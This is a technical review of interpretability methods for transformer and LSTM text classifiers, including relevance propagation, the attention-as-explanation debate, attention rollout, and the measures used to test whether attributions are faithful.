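Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need information about each word's position. Some models add a position vector to each word's vector at the start. Others, including Llama, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier methods lose the relevance that belongs to this information.

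If the model adds a position component $P$ to a word component $E$, the ordinary rule for sums divides the relevance between them in proportion to $P$ and $E$. If the model instead rotates the queries and keys to encode position, relevance must reach the queries and keys before it can reach the positions, which happens with AttnLRP but not with CP-LRP. Bakish and colleagues use AttnLRP's product rule to assign part of the relevance to the rotations in every layer. They then add up the positive relevances of the word and its positions and discard the negative ones.

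On film reviews classified by Llama 2, restoring the most relevant tokens first gave an area of 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. The position relevances alone reached 0.771, so they are quite informative about which tokens matter. For next-word prediction with Llama 3, the result improved only from 0.559 to 0.562. With image transformers, removing the most relevant parts first gave worse results than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons.

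How the relevances are added up may matter as much as the position rules. Without separate positive totals for each layer, the result on film reviews fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. But discarding negative relevance means that the final heatmap no longer adds up to the score and omits evidence against the prediction. A user who needs the heatmap to match the score, or to show that evidence, would need to keep the signed relevances.

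### Rules for single operations

Every new type of layer has so far required new rules and usually new software. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this by writing rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their program, DynamicLRP, works backwards through the record of operations that standard software keeps for computing gradients. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks, including speech models and language models without attention.

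The record lacks some of the values that LRP needs. For instance, the software doesn't store the numbers added in a sum, because the gradient doesn't depend on them. When DynamicLRP reaches such a step, it postpones the division of relevance and leaves a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It then continues backwards until it can reconstruct the missing values, and completes the postponed steps. For questions about a text, the token to which DynamicLRP assigned the most relevance lay in the correct answer 93.70% of the time for RoBERTa-large and 95.06% for Flan-T5-large.

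A method that covers an operation may still lack a sensible rule for it. Lee and Millan Arias describe a rule for addition that shares relevance among the inputs in proportion to their absolute values. If a network adds 3 and −1 to get 2, and the relevance of the result is also 2, the rule assigns 1.5 to the 3 and 0.5 to the −1. These sum to the correct total, but the positive relevance of the −1 makes it look as if it raised the result, when it lowered it.

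Working with single operations also makes the explanation depend more on how a programmer has arranged the calculation. Treating larger blocks as units, as You and colleagues propose, would reduce this dependence, but each kind of block would again need its own rule.

### Relevance of internal components

LRP also assigns a relevance to every neuron between the output and the input, so researchers can use it to find the parts of a network that contributed most to a prediction. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did this for attention heads, stopping the backward pass at the layer of interest instead of continuing to the words. The paper concluded that a few specialised heads contribute most to the model's predictions and that the others can be removed.

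Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find individual relevant neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given "The ice bear lives in the", the model continued with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified a highly relevant neuron in layer 17, and the texts that activated it most were about cold temperatures. For a sentence about children who love sugar, it identified a neuron in layer 18 associated with sweets. When the researchers switched off the first neuron and strongly amplified the second, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

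This shows that the neurons can affect the output, but it is weak evidence that relevance identifies the neurons behind the original prediction. Strongly amplifying a neuron can change the text even if it played no part in that prediction. A better test would switch off the most relevant neurons in many sentences and compare the effect with that of switching off equally active neurons with low relevance. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation of the AttnLRP software LXT, extends the same procedure to the latents of sparse autoencoders.

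Other work aims to find circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together. The direct way is to alter one component at a time and measure the effect, which takes many runs of a large model. A backward pass can score all the components at once and so narrow down the candidates for these experiments. RelP (relevance patching) uses relevance to find circuits in language models, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) presents another efficient way to attribute predictions to components. The ambiguities in the product and softmax rules matter even more for components than for words, because the relevance of a query or key depends directly on those rules.

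## Attention weights as explanations

LRP needs special rules to pass relevance through an attention layer. Many researchers have used the attention weights themselves as a simpler explanation. The model already computes them for every prediction, they are positive and add up to 1, and they are easy to draw over a text as a heatmap. If a network classifies a film review as negative and its highest weight is on "waste", researchers using this approach would take "waste" to be the reason.

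The debate about this conclusion mostly concerns simple networks with a single attention layer, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes. Typically, a two-way LSTM reads the text and produces a vector $h_t$ at each position $t$. The attention layer gives each position a weight $\alpha_t$, and a linear layer with weights $\theta$ turns the weighted sum of the vectors into a score. Apart from a bias,

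$$f = \theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

The score is a weighted average of the numbers $s_t$, one for each position. Treating the weight on "waste" as the reason for the prediction takes three premises:

- Positions with higher weights have more influence on the score.
- The vector at the position of "waste" represents that word, not the rest of the review.
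- With very different weights, the network would have made a different prediction.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks with attention on ten datasets. Seven were for binary classification of texts such as film reviews, news and hospital discharge summaries, two were for question answering, and one (SNLI) was for natural language inference.

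They first compared the attention weights with absolute gradients and with leave-one-out scores, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table gives the mean correlation for each of the two classes. In the last column, a small layer that processes each word separately replaces the LSTM.

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, no LSTM |
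|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (two topics) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |

The correlations are weak with the LSTM and much stronger without it. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the LSTM mixes information from the whole text into every vector, so the weight on a position no longer applies to a single word. They concede that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are ground truth, and that many unimportant words could add noise to the correlations. But such noise should also have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was considerably higher on every dataset except SNLI.

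In their other experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction, even in texts where one word had a very high weight. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both.

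This can happen if the LSTM has spread the reviewer's opinion through the text so that $s_t$ is close to −4.6 at every position. Any set of weights in the formula then gives a score of about −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01.

In some cases, though, changing the weights did change the prediction, such as when the network predicted that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace think a few telling words decide these cases.

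### Removing weights in order

The weak correlations could arise because the LSTM mixes the vectors, even if the weights identified the important ones. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) therefore tested only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the final decision. They used four datasets of questions and reviews, with five or ten classes. Some of their networks applied attention to words, while others applied it to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1.

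Removing the highest attention weight usually changed the class probabilities more than removing a random one. But in the sentence-level networks with recurrent encoders, removing the highest weight left the predicted class unchanged in more than 84% of documents.

Serrano and Smith then removed weights in order until the predicted class changed. In 10 of the 16 networks with an encoder, ranking positions by the slope of the prediction with respect to each weight needed fewer removals than ranking them by the weights themselves for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the slope ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the weight ranking did. This is understandable because, in the formula above, the slope of the score with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $s_t$, which a heatmap of weights leaves out.

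The results again depended on the encoder. Networks with recurrent encoders that attended directly to words often kept their prediction until a large share of the positions had been removed. Networks with convolutional encoders, which mix only nearby words, changed their predictions sooner. In networks without an encoder, the attention weights ranked positions about as well as the slopes did, or better.

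These results are evidence against the premise that higher attention weights mean more influence, even when "words" refers only to the vectors entering the attention layer. They do not show that attention is uninformative, since ranking by attention weight usually did better than a random order.

### What a fair test requires

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accept the weak correlations but reject the experiment with altered weights. The component that computes a network's attention weights is trained together with the other layers. Jain and Wallace disconnected this component and chose new weights for each text separately, so they did not show that any trained network would produce those weights. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so it is easy to find another set of 179 weights that gives the same single score.

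Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a fair test begins with a task that needs attention, so they compared normal networks with networks forced to weight all positions equally. They also trained networks from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The weights were quite stable on SST but varied considerably for patients without diabetes, so the altered weights are less remarkable for those patients.

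Finally, they trained complete alternative networks to imitate an ordinary network's predictions $\hat y_b$ while producing different weights. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the difference between the predictions, the second measures the difference between the attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The last column measures how much the alternative network's attention weights differ from the original ones, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69.

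| Dataset | Normal | Equal weights | Trained alternative | Difference in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |

Attention hardly helps on the two news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded them from the later tests. One of the excluded datasets is 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found their weakest correlations.

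On the other four datasets, networks with the same accuracy can have quite different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that these differences are smaller than those Jain and Wallace found text by text. But on IMDB, a slightly higher $\lambda$ gave a difference of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905. This strongly supports the original claim, at least on that dataset. However, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for inference between sentences.

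Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence in favour of attention comes from giving the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On IMDB, this network's F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the LSTM's weights and 0.700 with weights from an alternative network. Ordinary attention weights therefore carry information about which words are useful for the task, but this doesn't establish that the LSTM relied on those words. The alternative network may have moved the useful information to other positions. Its weights would then not help a word-by-word network, but they could still correctly show where the alternative network found that information.

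The two sides also mean different things by "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention provides one possible explanation, so a second set of weights does not make the first one wrong. This is reasonable if the aim is a rationale that people find convincing. But they agree that if the aim is to learn why a network made a particular prediction, the alternatives are a problem and their own results should make researchers cautious.

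Both sides agree that attention weights often differ from other measures of importance, and that they do not reliably identify the one true reason for a prediction. They disagree about the premise that different weights would have led to a different prediction, and about how to test it. A low weight also does not prove that the network ignored a word. *The elephant in the interpretability room* describes a training method that lowers the weights on chosen words even though the network demonstrably still relies on them.

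### The vector behind the weight

Transformers have the same problem in every attention layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of one attention head at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. The contribution of position $j$ is the whole product, so they measure its length, or norm, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. Suppose a head attends to two words:

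| Word | Weight | Transformed vector | Weight times vector | Norm of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
| dull | 0.2 | (−3, −4) | (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.0 |

The attention weight of "the" is four times that of "dull", but "dull" contributes two and a half times as much to the output. The output, (−0.36, −0.48), points in the same direction as the vector for "dull".

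Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT using 992 Wikipedia passages. The marker that separates two pieces of text often gets very high weights, but its transformed vectors are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this marker, so short vectors tend to offset high weights. This explains an earlier finding that changing the marker's weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Frequent words also tended to have shorter vectors, but their weights showed no such trend.

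Kobayashi and colleagues also used a translation network to match German words with their English counterparts, a task for which human answers exist. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when they chose the word with the highest weight and 25.0% when they chose the one with the largest norm.

The norm still doesn't fully explain a prediction. Like the norm of a gradient, it has no sign, and a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

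### Attention rollout

Norms correct the weights within one layer, but after the first layer each vector already contains information from several words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to trace the weights back to the original words. They average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer into one matrix $W$. A transformer also adds each position's old vector to the output of the attention layer, through what is called a residual connection. To allow for this, they mix $W$ equally with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiply the matrices of successive layers:

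$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde A_l = A_l\, \tilde A_{l-1}$$

The result, $\tilde A_l$, is called attention rollout. For example, suppose a two-layer network reads "not good" and predicts from the final vector at "good". In the first layer, "not" attends only to itself, while "good" gives a weight of 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself. In the second layer, "good" gives 0.1 to "not" and 0.9 to itself. Judged by the last layer alone, "not" seems unimportant.

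After mixing with the identity matrix, the weights from "good" to "not" and to itself are 0.4 and 0.6 in the first layer and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The rollout for "not" is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43, and for "good" it is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Without the residual connections, the values would be 0.82 for "not" and 0.18 for "good". Which word ranks first therefore depends on the assumption that the residual connections carry exactly half of the information.

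Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from the final vector to each word. In this example, the results are 0.45 for "not" and 0.60 for "good". The calculation becomes slow for long texts.

They tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, the rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each word was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. For a smaller version of BERT on a sentiment task, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, in the same order. Chefer and colleagues object that the paper compares the new methods only with raw attention and uses no benchmark whose correct answers are independent of the model.

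Later results for rollout are worse. You et al. found that its correlation with leave-one-out on BERT was 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB. Part of the problem may be that rollout averages the heads, which gives them all equal weight. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites removal experiments in which heads with high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important.

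### Comparisons on text classifiers

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, compared attention with other methods on several transformers. Their own method combines attention weights with gradients and internal vectors. For the token at position $i$, it adds up over the layers $l$

$$\hat\alpha_i^l \;\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_i^l} \cdot \left(A_i^l - R_i^l\right)$$

where $A_i^l$ is the token's vector in layer $l$, $\hat\alpha_i^l$ is its average attention weight and $f_c$ is the model's output for the class. $R_i^l$ is the vector at the same position in a reference text to which the model gives a probability below 0.001 for that class. The method makes one heatmap for each of 30 reference texts, keeps those that do best in a deletion test on the text in question, and averages them.

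The table shows results on SST-2. Each number is the area under a curve showing how much the predicted class's probability falls as the most important tokens are removed, so higher is better. AttCAT is an earlier method that combines attention, gradients and internal vectors without reference texts.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.386 | 0.260 | 0.303 | 0.244 |
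| Attention rollout | 0.329 | 0.195 | 0.303 | 0.244 |
| AttCAT | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.221 | 0.395 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.654 | 0.686 | 0.636 | 0.622 |

Rollout never beat raw attention here. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout favours the first words when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in GPT-2 and Llama-2. Raw attention wasn't always the weakest method, since it beat AttCAT on GPT-2 and, on BERT, beat an older form of LRP on all four main datasets. Han and colleagues did not test CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

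Raw attention and rollout also rank the words in the same order whichever class is being explained. The rank correlation between the explanations for two classes was 1.00 in nearly every case, because the model computes one set of attention weights for all classes. Such a heatmap can't show whether a word is evidence for a positive review or a negative one.

Contrast-CAT selects its heatmaps with a deletion test and is then scored on deletion tests. This selection accounts for most of its large lead on BERT, where its average over four datasets was 0.696 with selection and 0.556 without it. The best competing method averaged 0.534. The same experiment suggests that attention weights are modestly useful, since including them raised the average without selection from 0.506 to 0.556.

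Attention weights can also help to predict which words people will consider important. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to do this using the attention weights between each token and BERT's classification token. On a task it had not been trained on, the network matched human annotations better than 13 other methods. Its F1 score on film reviews was 0.398, compared with 0.350 for the next best method. Because the network learned from annotators' choices, its success is not evidence that BERT relied on the same words.

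## Faithfulness and plausibility, and how they are measured

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can match the words that people would highlight, as Mihaila's network learned to do, but not reflect what the classifier computed.

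An explanation can help people and still be unfaithful. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking heatmaps more and so make better decisions, although no heatmap would contain anything about the classifier's reasons. The opposite case is the linear newsgroup classifier whose heatmaps marked the name "henry" as evidence that a post was about space. A reader would take this for a mistake, but the name did raise the score.

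A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do the most harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly believes that the accompanying explanation is the model's reason. They recommend testing faithfulness without using human judgements of the explanation or the correct labels, since a method also has to explain wrong predictions. They also expect every explanation to lose some information about the model, so they suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, although they do not propose a scale.

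Existing tests, they find, rest on three assumptions:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. Part of the dispute about attention weights depends on this.
- A model that makes similar decisions about similar inputs reasons similarly about them, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deletion tests depend on this.

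The toy sentence "not good film" violates the third assumption, because "not" has no effect unless "good" follows it.

### A stricter definition

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a set of interventions, such as masking words. The first condition, agreement, is that the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention:

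$$|\Delta z - \hat{\Delta} z| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the measured change in the score, $\hat{\Delta} z$ is the change predicted from the attribution alone, and $\xi$ is the largest error allowed. The second condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for inputs altered in this way.

The toy classifier shows why the set of interventions matters. The second column of this table gives the score of the full sentence minus its score without the listed words. The other columns give the sum of those words' attributions:

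| Words removed | Measured difference | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −4 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| good | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| not, good | −2.5 | −6.5 | −2.25 | −2 |
| all three | −2 | −6.5 | −2 | −2 |

Leave-one-out is exact when a single word is removed but wrong by 4 or more for the larger removals. Shapley values are wrong by 2 or more when either "not" or "good" is removed alone, but nearly right when both are removed.

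The validity condition addresses the worry that Hase and colleagues raised about masked texts. It also suits the paper's model, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which learned to reconstruct texts with masked tokens, but most existing classifiers would fail it. The paper defines a token's attribution as the effect of masking it, so agreement is automatic for single tokens and only larger changes test it.

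### Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual summary of Samek and colleagues' deletion test is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in the model's output over all the steps. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class and $x_{\setminus 1..i}$ is the text without its $i$ highest-ranked words,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl[\,p(x) - p(x_{\setminus 1..i})\,\bigr]$$

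A higher value counts as evidence of faithfulness.

The toy classifier gives "not good film" a probability of 0.88 of being a bad review. Removing "not", "good" and "film" in that order changes the probability to 0.12, 0.38 and 0.50, for an AOPC of 0.55. Removing "film" before "good" gives 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, for an AOPC of 0.63. The second ranking scores higher even though it places "film", which had no effect on the original prediction, above "good". This happens because "good" is strong evidence for a good review once "not" is gone, so leaving it in keeps the probability of a bad review low. None of the methods tried on this sentence ranks the words in the order "not", "film", "good".

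DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human highlights, proposed two measures for a set of chosen words $r$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the chosen words are missing, so it should be high. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. A low value is good, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out, despite the measure's name. For the toy sentence, the two measures recommend different explanations:

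| Chosen words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| good | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| not, good | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The word "not" alone scores best on comprehensiveness, and adding "good" lowers the score, but the whole phrase scores perfectly on sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that these are the best possible measures, and they say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

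Both measures depend on how the classifier treats incomplete texts. This especially affects sufficiency, which may leave the classifier only a few words. Feng and colleagues' model, for example, became more confident when a question about Tesla was cut to the single word "did". That word therefore has a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than the complete question's score of zero.

A deletion test can also resemble the method it is used to evaluate. Its first step is the same calculation as leave-one-out, so if both remove words in the same way, no method can score higher than leave-one-out at that step. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) cites critics who regard such measures as attribution methods themselves. A program could search for the order of removal with the highest AOPC and present it as an explanation. That order would get the best score by definition,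 but for the toy sentence it would rank "film" above "good".

### Scores that differ between models

Edin and colleagues show that even perfect attributions can get different AOPC scores on different models. They use two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

The weights are the correct attributions. Removing inputs from the highest weight to the lowest reduces the output of $f_1$ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The average for $f_2$ is 0.90, which is higher only because $f_2$ relies mainly on one input.

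Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could achieve for the model and text, and to rescale the score:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{lowest}}{\mathrm{highest} - \mathrm{lowest}}$$

In the toy example the limits are 0.25 and 0.63, so the order "not", "good", "film" gets about 0.77.

The limits vary widely. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. Normalising sometimes changed the ranking of the models considerably. On AG News, the rank correlation between the models' original and normalised comprehensiveness scores was 0.25. The ranking of the attribution methods within a model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99.

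Normalisation is therefore important for comparing models but usually unnecessary for comparing methods on one model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading conferences and journals that compare unnormalised scores between models, including the work by Hase and colleagues, and say that the conclusions of these studies may need to be re-examined.

Finding the exact limits requires a run for each of the $N!$ possible orders. An approximate search that keeps the best few partial orders took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens on BERT, although the AG News models needed a much wider search. Normalisation doesn't correct the other faults of deletion tests, since the order that does the most damage still gets the highest score.

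### Predicting the size of a change

Deletion curves use only the order of the attributions. Other measures compare their sizes with the measured effects. One of these is infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey credit to Yeh and colleagues. When the changes to the text consist of removing sets of words $S$, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_S \Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{t \in S} \phi_t - \bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

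where $\phi_t$ is the attribution of the word at position $t$. This is the average squared error of predictions like those in the table for the toy sentence. If the test removes one word at a time, leave-one-out has an infidelity of zero by construction. If it removes the whole text, the infidelity is zero for every method whose attributions add up to the difference from the blank text. Yeh and colleagues also showed that each distribution of changes has its own best attribution, the solution of a least-squares problem much like the one LIME solves. Choosing the changes therefore largely determines which method will win.

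Sometimes no set of attributions can pass the test. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two words is present, and the text contains both. Removing either word alone doesn't change the output, so each attribution should be 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the attributions should add up to 1. Edin and colleagues use this example to criticise a related measure that requires exact agreement. Such a failure reflects the limits of giving each word a single number, so it isn't evidence against any particular method.

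Some tests instead measure stability, for example as the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by no more than a fixed distance. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this is hard to apply to text, which can't change gradually. Stability is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that gave every text the same heatmap would be perfectly stable. A faithful gradient heatmap, in fact, has to change abruptly wherever the network's slopes do.

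### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which retrains the model so that its unfamiliarity with altered inputs does not distort the results. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the experimenter removes the highest-ranked share of features from the data, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. If the attribution method is good, accuracy should fall much more than it does when random features are removed. A companion test, KAR (keep and retrain), keeps only the highest-ranked features, which should preserve accuracy if the method is good.

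The new model was trained on the altered texts, but it is not the model that the attributions explain. Suppose a heatmap correctly shows that the newsgroup classifier relied on names such as "henry". After ROAR removes the names, the new classifier can learn from "orbit" and "spacecraft" instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct explanation scores poorly. ROAR therefore measures whether the features carry information that the rest of the text lacks, which is more useful for studying a dataset than for explaining one classifier.

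The gaps can also reveal the label. If a method always removed the first words of positive reviews and the last words of negative ones, the new classifier could learn the label from the position of the gaps. Accuracy would stay high in both tests, so the method would fail ROAR and pass KAR for reasons unrelated to the quality of its explanations. Retraining also takes so much computation that researchers have used it only on a small scale.

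### Planted evidence and human highlights

Experimenters can test attribution methods against a known answer by planting a cue in the training data. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues in which experimenters insert words that give away the label, check that the trained model uses them, and test whether attribution methods rank them near the top. The check is essential because a model may ignore a planted cue. The protocol gives direct evidence about what the model relied on, but a method that finds a single decisive word may still fail when evidence is spread over several phrases.

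DeYoung and colleagues use a different kind of reference, human highlights. They measure the overlap between the words a model selects and those that annotators marked as evidence. If the annotator marks "not good film" and the model selects "not good", both selected words are correct and two of the three marked words are found, so the F1 score is 0.8. When a method scores every word, they measure how well the scores separate marked words from the rest.

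The annotators agreed fairly well with one another on the six datasets where the researchers measured agreement, with average Cohen's kappa values from 0.62 to 0.85 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the original highlights for the film reviews did not mark all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues collected new ones for part of the data.

Comparing explanations with annotators' highlights measures plausibility, even when the highlights are complete, because a classifier may rely on words that no annotator would choose. A method that explained the newsgroup classifier correctly would lose points for highlighting "henry". Sarpong and Commey report that methods that do well on deletion tests often fail to find the words that annotators mark in ERASER. The methods may be at fault, or the models may use different evidence from the annotators, and overlap scores cannot distinguish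 these two possibilities.

### Ten measures on the same classifiers

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) scored nine attribution methods on ten faithfulness measures. For text classifiers, they used an LSTM and a transformer for each of two datasets, IMDb film reviews and AG News. One of the nine methods is their own, a network trained to produce attributions directly from the text.

The table gives two of the ten measures for the IMDb transformer, and each method's average rank over all ten. Deletion is the area under the probability curve as the highest-ranked words are removed, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a blank text and adds the highest-ranked words first, so higher is better. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with the weighted linear fit described earlier, and Gradient SHAP is a sampling-based variant of integrated gradients. Occlusion and feature ablation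 remove parts of the input.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 0.189 | 0.806 | 2.1 |
| Occlusion | 0.210 | 0.760 | 3.6 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.210 | 0.760 | 4.0 |
| Feature ablation | 0.220 | 0.760 | 5.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.307 | 0.766 | 5.6 |
| Gradient | 0.363 | 0.770 | 5.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.599 | 0.800 | 6.4 |
| LIME | 0.638 | 0.817 | 6.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.655 | 0.819 | 5.5 |

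Kernel SHAP is the best method on insertion and the worst on deletion. Apart from ties, the two measures rank the eight existing methods in exactly opposite orders, which the average rank does not show.

The results for LIME and Kernel SHAP are weak evidence of how these methods perform in normal use, because Guo and colleagues allowed them only ten altered copies of each text, while Ribeiro and colleagues used thousands for LIME. A random ranking should give about the same area under the insertion and deletion curves, and these two methods have the smallest gaps between their areas, so their rankings may have been close to random. If so, insertion scores near 0.82 do not indicate quality, and deletion is the more informative measure here.

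The methods' ranking also changes with the classifier and the dataset. LIME had the worst average rank on the IMDb LSTM but came fourth on the AG News LSTM. On AG News, occlusion tied with DeepFaith for first place on both classifiers. However, some of the AG News figures look doubtful. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient have identical values to three decimals on at least eight of the ten measures for both classifiers, which is very unlikely for two different methods.

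DeepFaith leads partly because of how it was trained. Guo and colleagues first trained the network on existing attributions that had passed a filter based on the same ten measures, then trained it further to predict the effects of removals. They also offer a proof that one attribution can be optimal on all ten measures at once, provided that the sums of its scores put every possible set of removals in the right order. Their scores can't be negative, so the toy sentence has no such attribution, because removing "not" and "good" together lowers the probability of a bad review less than removing "not" alone.

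Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness measures correlate weakly with one another and that a method ranked highest by one is often ranked lowest by another. Calling one method "more faithful" therefore means little without specifying the measure, the replacement for removed words and the model.

### SHAP on the internal features of a language model

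Attribution methods can also score internal features, which an experimenter can change directly. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on the latents of a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the latents, and used SHAP to score each latent's contribution to the probe's output. They then raised one latent at a time in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

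The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects for 116 latents. Importance compares only their sizes, while direction also accounts for their signs.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

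SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 sentences were weakly informative about which latents matter, but not about whether those latents make the next word more positive or more negative. The linear probe's weights predicted this direction much better. SHAP scores for individual sentences predicted it better than the averages did, but the correlations were still below 0.15.

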